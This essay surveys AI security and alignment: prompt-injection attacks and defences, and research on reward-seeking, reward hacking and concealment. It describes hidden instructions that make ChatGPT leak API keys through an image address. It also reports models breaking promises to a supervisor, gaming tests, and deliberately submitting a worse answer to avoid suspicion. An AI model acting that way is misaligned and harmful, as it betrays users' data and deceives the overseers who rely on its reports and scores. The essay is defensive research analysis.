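Half of the problems involve an adversary, but only one of the five alignment problems does, and that adversary need not be a person. If developers train one model to score well on another model's estimate of what people want, the training rewards the first model for finding errors in the estimate, much as an attacker looks for adversarial examples.

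Hendrycks and colleagues do not use the phrase "security mindset", but they cite Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* when they suggest that systems built to withstand adversaries may also cope better with rare accidents. Like Yudkowsky's Coral, they think developers should not leave safety until the end. They cite the internet as an example, because its designers did not plan for security and decades of patches had still left its defences incomplete.

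### Instructions hidden in data

A threat model is harder to write for a large language model (LLM) than for an image classifier, because someone attacking a classifier wants a wrong label, while a language model can write almost anything for almost any purpose. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) points out that the field has fallen back on very general definitions of safety, such as requiring that a model not produce outputs that can harm others.

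Prompt injection is an attack in which a language model follows instructions in text it was meant to treat as data. The programmer Simon Willison named it in 2022. It is most dangerous in an agent, a system in which the model can use tools, for example to search files, send email or spend money.

*We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) described an attack on ChatGPT demonstrated by a researcher named Bargury. The attacker shares a document with the victim's Google Drive. It looks like a company's meeting policy, but it also contains 300 words of instructions in white, size-one type. When the victim asks ChatGPT to summarize a recent meeting, the hidden text tells it to search the drive for API keys, which programs use as passwords, and add them to a web address. The address is part of a command to load an image, so loading the image sends the keys to an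 outside server.

Databases have had a similar problem. A website may build a command in SQL, the usual database language, by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a name. If the visitor typed SQL, the database may run it. The fix is to send the structure of the command first and the visitor's text separately, so that the database can treat the text only as a value. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, explain that this works because SQL has a grammar that lets a program distinguish commands from values. A language model, by contrast, receives its instructions and documents as a single stream of ordinary language, and it is trained to follow instructions wherever they appear. A warning that the next passage is only data is part of the same stream, so an attacker can imitate or contradict it.

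In 2024, Schneier compared prompt injection to John Draper's exploitation of the telephone network in the 1970s. Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Reminds LLM Engineers About the Risks of Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities* quotes him explaining that commands to the phone switches travelled along the same path as voices. According to codingwithroby's *Prompt Injection Is the Input Bug of the Agent Era*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that prompt injection might be more dangerous than SQL injection, because today's models lack the separation between commands and data that helps protect databases.

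A paper presented at a leading AI conference in July 2026 argues that nobody can make large language models fully secure because of the way they identify who is instructing them, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*. The researchers exploited this flaw to get popular models to explain how to synthesize cocaine, among other things that their training should have prevented.

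### Filters

Many developers have tried to get the model, or a second model that screens its inputs, to recognise malicious text. This resembles what Yudkowsky called ordinary paranoia, since a filter works best against the attacks its designers had in mind. One detector, Attention Tracker, scored perfectly on standard tests but missed 69% of the attacks in another collection. An adaptive attack that changed only the separators between pieces of text got past the detector every time.

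The broadest test of such defences is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr and colleagues. They tested twelve published defences and broke most of them with success rates above 90%. The original evaluations of most of the twelve had found almost no successful attacks, but they had used fixed collections of attacks, a practice Carlini and colleagues had warned image researchers against in 2019.

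Training and filtering can still make attacks less likely to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, working as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%, so some targets seem to have been much harder than others. But an attacker can send a hundred emails very cheaply, and a 63% success rate is far too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

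### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The alternative is to design the agent so that a successful injection can do little damage. Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. As *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes it, a privileged model plans and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but can only return values. Like password hashing, this is closer to Yudkowsky's deep security, because the designer no longer has to assume that a model will refuse malicious instructions.

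Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes. The privileged model writes a short program that opens the notes, asks the quarantined model for the address, and sends the report there. Instructions hidden in the notes cannot add a step to the program, but they can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and permitted readers. Before the program uses a tool, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy, and here it could refuse to send a private report to an address from an untrusted document.

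CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and attacks for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues, who report these figures, add that CaMeL used nearly three times as much text as the undefended agent. CaMeL's designers also found ways to leak information that the labels did not track. In one of these, the attacker makes the program stop with an error under certain conditions, so the error reveals that those conditions were met.

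Even a perfect implementation of CaMeL would leave some gaps. It controls an agent's actions, but a poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary. The labels may also be wrong if a user pastes in an attacker's text, because the system trusts whatever the user enters. Some tasks require untrusted text to affect what the agent does, such as adding every meeting request in an inbox to a calendar. CaMeL can ask the user for approval, but people who see too many requests may stop reading them.

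Narisetty and colleagues, whose company LaunchSafe makes security tools for agents, warned that most of the evidence for these designs also came from fixed attacks. They ran their own test on Progent, which checks each use of a tool against rules about what the agent may do. Another language model writes the rules and can loosen them as the task proceeds, so they wrote an attack that disguised the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already approved. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and averaged three runs over three simulated applications:

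| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which is a sign of a weak attack according to Carlini and colleagues' checklist. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey. One of the three applications had no successful attacks even without a defence, so the comparison depends on the other two. The experiment shows that Progent stops ordinary attacks but greatly reduces the number of tasks completed. It provides little evidence of how well Progent would withstand a skilled attacker.

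It can also be hard to say which leaks count as failures. An honest reply to an email asking whether a user is free on Tuesday reveals something private. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026) says that an injection breaks security if it lets the attacker distinguish between possible values of the user's data that he could not have distinguished through the task itself, whatever input he gave it. This gives the defence a precise claim to test, as Gilmer and colleagues had wanted for image classifiers.

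### Schneier on AI agents

In *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier (2023) doubted that anyone would ever fully secure language models against prompt injection. In August 2025 he wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure" against these attacks, and that most developers were pretending the problem did not exist.

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), published on the blog Schneier on Security by Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, applies a military model of decision-making (observe, orient, decide, act) to AI agents. A fighter pilot tries to go through these steps faster than the enemy, but speed does not help an agent whose enemy supplies its observations. An agent that searches the web has to read text from strangers to be useful. Schneier and Raghavan think the usual remedies give attackers new openings. Attackers can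 copy the marks developers use to set off untrusted text, or claim the higher rank developers give to some instructions. They conclude that an agent can have at most two of the qualities fast, smart and secure.

They also reject separate models because two models give an attacker twice as much to attack. This seems hasty, since CaMeL does not depend on the quarantined model resisting an attack. CaMeL's results also suggest a gradual trade-off, in which an agent gives up some speed and ability for a good deal of security. A reader objected to their claim that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations, pointing out that shops and hospitals depend on fallible people and still work fairly well.

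In January 2026, Schneier and Raghavan compared language models with fallible human workers in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security. A drive-through worker would not hand over the money in the cash drawer just because a customer included it in an order. The worker knows what the job involves, notices when something is odd, and can ask a manager. Schneier and Raghavan say that developers can block known tricks, but that no general safeguard is possible with today's models. They call the problem unsolvable at one point, but later admit that nobody knows whether a language model can be made immune. For the restaurant, they recommend a model that is trained narrowly to take food orders and passes everything else to a manager.

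The following month, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) took a more practical approach in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, which treats prompt injection as the first of seven stages in an attack. The attacker then overcomes the model's safety training, finds out what the agent can reach, makes the instructions persist, sends new commands, spreads to other systems, and finally does damage. Real attacks may skip stages. In one demonstration, researchers hid instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, Google's assistant opened Zoom and secretly streamed video of the user.

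Schneier and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker will get in and to stop the attack at a later stage, for example by limiting what the agent may do. This is defence in depth, and it could have the problem Dung and Mai described, where every layer fails for the same reason. Filters that rely on similar language models might well fail together, but a limit that the operating system enforces still holds after an attacker has fooled the model.

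Willison (2026) similarly agreed in August with another researcher that the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker is in a sandbox, a closed environment with few permissions. He recommended restricting the agent's network connections and keeping passwords and personal files out of its reach. A reader then pointed out that the attack that had prompted his post was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed instructions from the malicious website. Willison agreed and described it as an attack through a confusing environment. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would have missed this attack, but a sandbox could still have limited the damage.

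## Whether AI failures are adversarial, 2016 to 2026

A prompt injection has a human author, but an AI system can also fail when nobody is attacking it. A search may find a way to score highly that its designers overlooked, as AIXI does when it seizes its reward channel. Training may produce a system with a goal its designers did not intend, but which happened to go with high scores during training. Or a finished system may realise that its makers would object to its plans and conceal them. Only the last of these systems is an adversary in the sense that Kohno's students learned. Yudkowsky's argument covers all three kinds of failure, but several critics who accept what he says about loopholes doubt that it applies to the other two.

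### From loopholes to other goals

One such critic, commenting under the Arbital article, thought it sensible to "conservatively assume that your maximizers might maximize really well," but much more speculative to assume that training may produce a malicious superintelligence whenever it does something impressive.

The commenter explained the difference with two goals, X and Y. If developers optimize a system for X and dislike the result, they chose the wrong X. If they optimize for X and get a system that pursues Y, they may have chosen the right X and still failed, because Y only had to match X during training. The commenter expected most serious people to agree that this can happen, but the article had not explained why it is like facing an intelligent attacker.

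One reply was based on evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people have no explicit drive to maximize their descendants and need technical training even to understand the criterion. On this view, optimizing a system for one goal, X, normally produces a system that pursues a different goal, Y. The link to cryptography was that an advanced system pursuing Y may pose as one that pursues X. Developers who have removed every difference they noticed between X and Y are then like a designer who has patched every known hole, and they need the same written reasoning and outside review.

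This answer makes the comparison depend on whether the system hides that it is pursuing Y. If it pursued Y openly, ordinary tests would often reveal it, at least in situations like the ones the developers had tested.

The comments also include an objection about priorities. Some proposals for controlling AI would make it a hundred times as expensive, or would work only if AI developed in an unlikely way. The objector argued that these problems would probably stop anyone from using the proposals, whereas the flaws found with a security mindset are troubling but may not be fatal. Working on those flaws leaves less time for the fatal problems. The objector preferred to find some workable approaches first and become more conservative later, and guessed that the same order would have suited the early days of cryptography. This plan requires AI to improve slowly enough to leave time to become more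 conservative, and the objector found the arguments for very sudden gains implausible.

### Low failure rates without an opponent

Ben Pace's *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) tries to explain how an adversary could arise if nobody set out to build one. Pace relies on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that training tries out an enormous number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence would also score well, because scoring well gets it kept and used. Christiano did not know how often training would come across such a policy. Pace concluded that a flawed AI might be like a bridge that looks for its own weak points and hides them until it can fall down all at once.

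This is why Pace was not reassured by the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had written that one would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have a way to correct an AI's objective after it misbehaved. Corrections work if the first sign of trouble is small, but when somebody breaks into a government computer system, the intruder is already inside by the time the staff notice.

Pace also doubted that seeing an AI's workings slightly better makes the AI slightly more secure. He imagined prisoners who do odd jobs around a prison. If the guards start watching office block 17, they can reward good work there, but prisoners who were digging a tunnel in that block will move to block 18. The guards get more useful work but no more security. These prisoners already want to escape, though, and the dispute is about whether an AI would want to.

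Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that there are several ways to avoid ever facing such an opponent. People might agree not to build the most powerful systems. Capable AIs might have no explicit goals, or might raise human abilities as fast as their own. Developers might learn to align systems a little more capable than themselves, and those systems could help align their successors. Shah still thought that some security-like care was necessary. If developers rely on a detector to stop a system from becoming an adversary, nothing is working against the detector at first, but a single random miss could create something that does. They therefore need "very low rates of failure—but in the absence of adversarial optimization."

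Whether failures are random or adversarial affects what testing can establish. If they are random, about three million trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, provided the trials resemble real use. Random trials give no such assurance against a search for inputs that cause failure, as Coral's one-kilobyte example showed.

A reader answered that Yudkowsky's institute also aims never to face an adversary, but thinks achieving this is most of the difficulty. Shah said this helped him understand the institute, but he pictured powerful AI differently. A system that ruthlessly pursued one simple goal would keep breaking common-sense rules, so he expected it to be useless long before it reached human ability. He thought a useful system would have to learn those rules, including the easy one that people do not want to die. Shah also hoped that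 smaller accidents would reveal dangers nobody had imagined. He said he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump in ability.

### Pope's 99 per cent

In 2023 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, rejected the comparison with security more completely. He thought machine learning differed from other fields as much as quantum mechanics differs from the physics of bouncing balls. He said engineers can often swap parts of a neural network without much effect, while swapping parts of a rocket would make it fail. A reader objected that these swaps are not random, and that a rocket probably has plenty of interchangeable parts too.

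Pope's argument about adaptation is stronger. If a security measure blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers learn to use the other 1%, and soon it blocks almost none. A training technique that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time keeps that success rate, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's settings, does not adapt to get around it. Pope therefore thought such a technique would be very close to a full solution.

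He is right that the figure would not fall, but he was considering a technique that developers use once. Suppose they use it on a hundred models and the failures are independent. The chance that at least one model has bad values is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%

without an adversary anywhere. The same sum applies to the behaviour of a single model. If it misbehaves on 1% of ordinary requests, the rate stays at 1% however many requests people make. Somebody who makes a hundred independent attempts to find a failure will succeed 63% of the time, and an attacker who learns from each attempt will do better. So whether 99% is enough depends on how many chances there are to fail and how bad one failure would be. Shah did not expect an adversary during training either, and he still asked for very low rates.

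Pope accepted that users attack finished models, but did not think good values required perfect resistance to those attacks. Pain, hunger or exhaustion could make any person act badly, and decent people try to avoid such situations. Similarly, ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations towards prompts that would make it break its own rules. A reader replied that an AI agent with a lasting goal might seek out such prompts, because getting round a constraint helps with almost any goal the constraint obstructs.

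Pope thought that raising children was a better guide than computer security, and joked about a parenting book on how to guarantee that children have exactly the goals their parents intend. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) analyses the training of both children and AI with one economic model. A trainer tells an agent what to do in some situations. The agent adjusts its preferences to fit, while giving some weight to the old ones, and acts on the adjusted preferences everywhere else. The best training generally overcorrects, demanding more than the trainer wants in the situations it covers to improve behaviour in the others. But a trainer who plans for bad outcomes may do better to undercorrect, or not to train at all. An agent with more flexible preferences can also be worse for the trainer, unless the trainer knows which preferences are possible and full alignment is among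 them. The model has no attacker, yet good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Because the model is purely theoretical, it does not measure how large the problem is for children or for AI.

Another reader told Pope that the difference between computer security and ordinary software engineering is whether the system is "thinking back". Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be thinking back and that a security mindset would be appropriate once one existed, but denied that the possibility of such an AI makes the training process an adversary today. The reader accepted this, but argued that most combinations of training objective and data would produce a misaligned AI, so developers need the security mindset when choosing them. Pope thought developers had already made enormous progress here, because models trained on a great deal of text are much better at inferring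 what people mean from limited instructions.

By this point they disagreed mainly about what training tends to produce. Pope had predicted that optimizing a network for some objective almost never gives it the goal of maximizing that objective. Water flows downhill, but it does not look for ways to get lower, such as digging out the bed of a lake. Likewise, language models predict text without having the goal of making text more predictable.

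### Models that try to please the grader

Experiments on OpenAI's o3 model give some evidence against that prediction. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model comes to prioritise what the grader rewards over the intended task. In one transcript, which they chose as a striking example, the model ignored a user's request for an odd number when a block of metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones.

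A model that tries to please the grader is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers want, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. Telling a model that the grader and the developers want different things does not settle which kind of model it is. Some models recognised this as a test, and one chose the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers faced a problem familiar in security, because the models they were testing could react to the test.

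So Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training instead of the prompt. They trained one copy of the model on about 9,200 invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy wrote in the style the grader preferred in its own documents, the model was following the grader. They tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but it often failed with the model trained to please users.

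They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise this often:

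| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern. On harmless questions of coding style, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on, but the increase was clear in only two of the four main tests. The 87% was close to the late model's rate before it read the documents, so the documents had not caused it to break promises.

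These results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. They may not hold for other models either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Pope's "almost never" looks too strong for o3, but training does not seem to produce the tendency every time.

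Some theoretical work tries to explain when training gives a system a tendency that nobody rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads when it is correlated with reproductive success. In a small simulation, the reward depended only on an action's quality, but actions could also have a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. If no action had the trait at the start, training could not produce it. A system can therefore acquire an unrewarded tendency without anything in the process working against its makers.

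Trying to please the grader could spread in this way because it works on every task, while most other habits work on only a few. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes this tendency more likely to take over. If real training behaves the same way, developers cannot remove the problem just by adding more kinds of task, the usual remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson. Researchers have mostly argued about such pressures without measuring them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and checks it on several training set-ups.

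### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking means scoring well on a training objective in a way its designers did not intend, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. It is the loophole in Yudkowsky's argument. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, among others, as evidence that models trained to cheat openly become more misaligned on prompts unlike those in training. Such training also seems to make models more inclined to produce what the grader prefers. In Højmark and colleagues' own style tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary version of an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, and 86 points for a version trained to reward hack. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

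*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same spread of bad behaviour. In training runs where the model learned to reward hack, misalignment rose clearly at about the point where the hacking began. It did not rise in the other runs. Inoculation prompts, which are instructions during training that present the cheating as acceptable, largely prevented the rise. Models trained with these prompts still cheated, but they scored about as well on alignment tests as models that had never cheated. Using invented documents to teach a model separately that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour did not work. The model would defend this belief even in a debate, but learning to cheat still made it more misaligned.

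The success of inoculation prompts fits poorly with comparing the model to an attacker. The prompts close no loopholes, and an attacker with settled plans would not give them up because somebody had approved of its methods. The model seems more likely to be learning something about what sort of system it is from the circumstances in which it cheats. That fits Pope's view that developers should study how training generalizes. But the good scores may be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide this kind of misalignment until something in the context triggers it, so a test without the trigger would miss it.

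There are also signs of deliberate concealment. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." They also report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In both cases the concealment served to get information or a score on the current task, so neither is evidence of a lasting plan against the developers. But the Mythos model did choose its answer to avoid suspicion, which is the behaviour that, according to the reply on Arbital, would make developers need a cryptographer's caution.

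### Training that spreads good behaviour

Good behaviour can spread beyond the training tasks too. In 2026, OpenAI researchers reported that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios improved its results on a broad range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models, since OpenAI had not published its training data. They trained a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, for 100 rounds, each with 16 attempts at 32 prompts. The model improved in subject areas outside its training and on separate alignment tests. It was also better at resisting prompts to play a harmful character.

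Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training data was not good enough for these newer models, which also had less room to improve. Even so, the experiment supports Pope's claim that training can make a model behave well in general without a separate defence for every possible failure.

A higher score on an alignment test is ambiguous if the model may be trying to please the grader. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.
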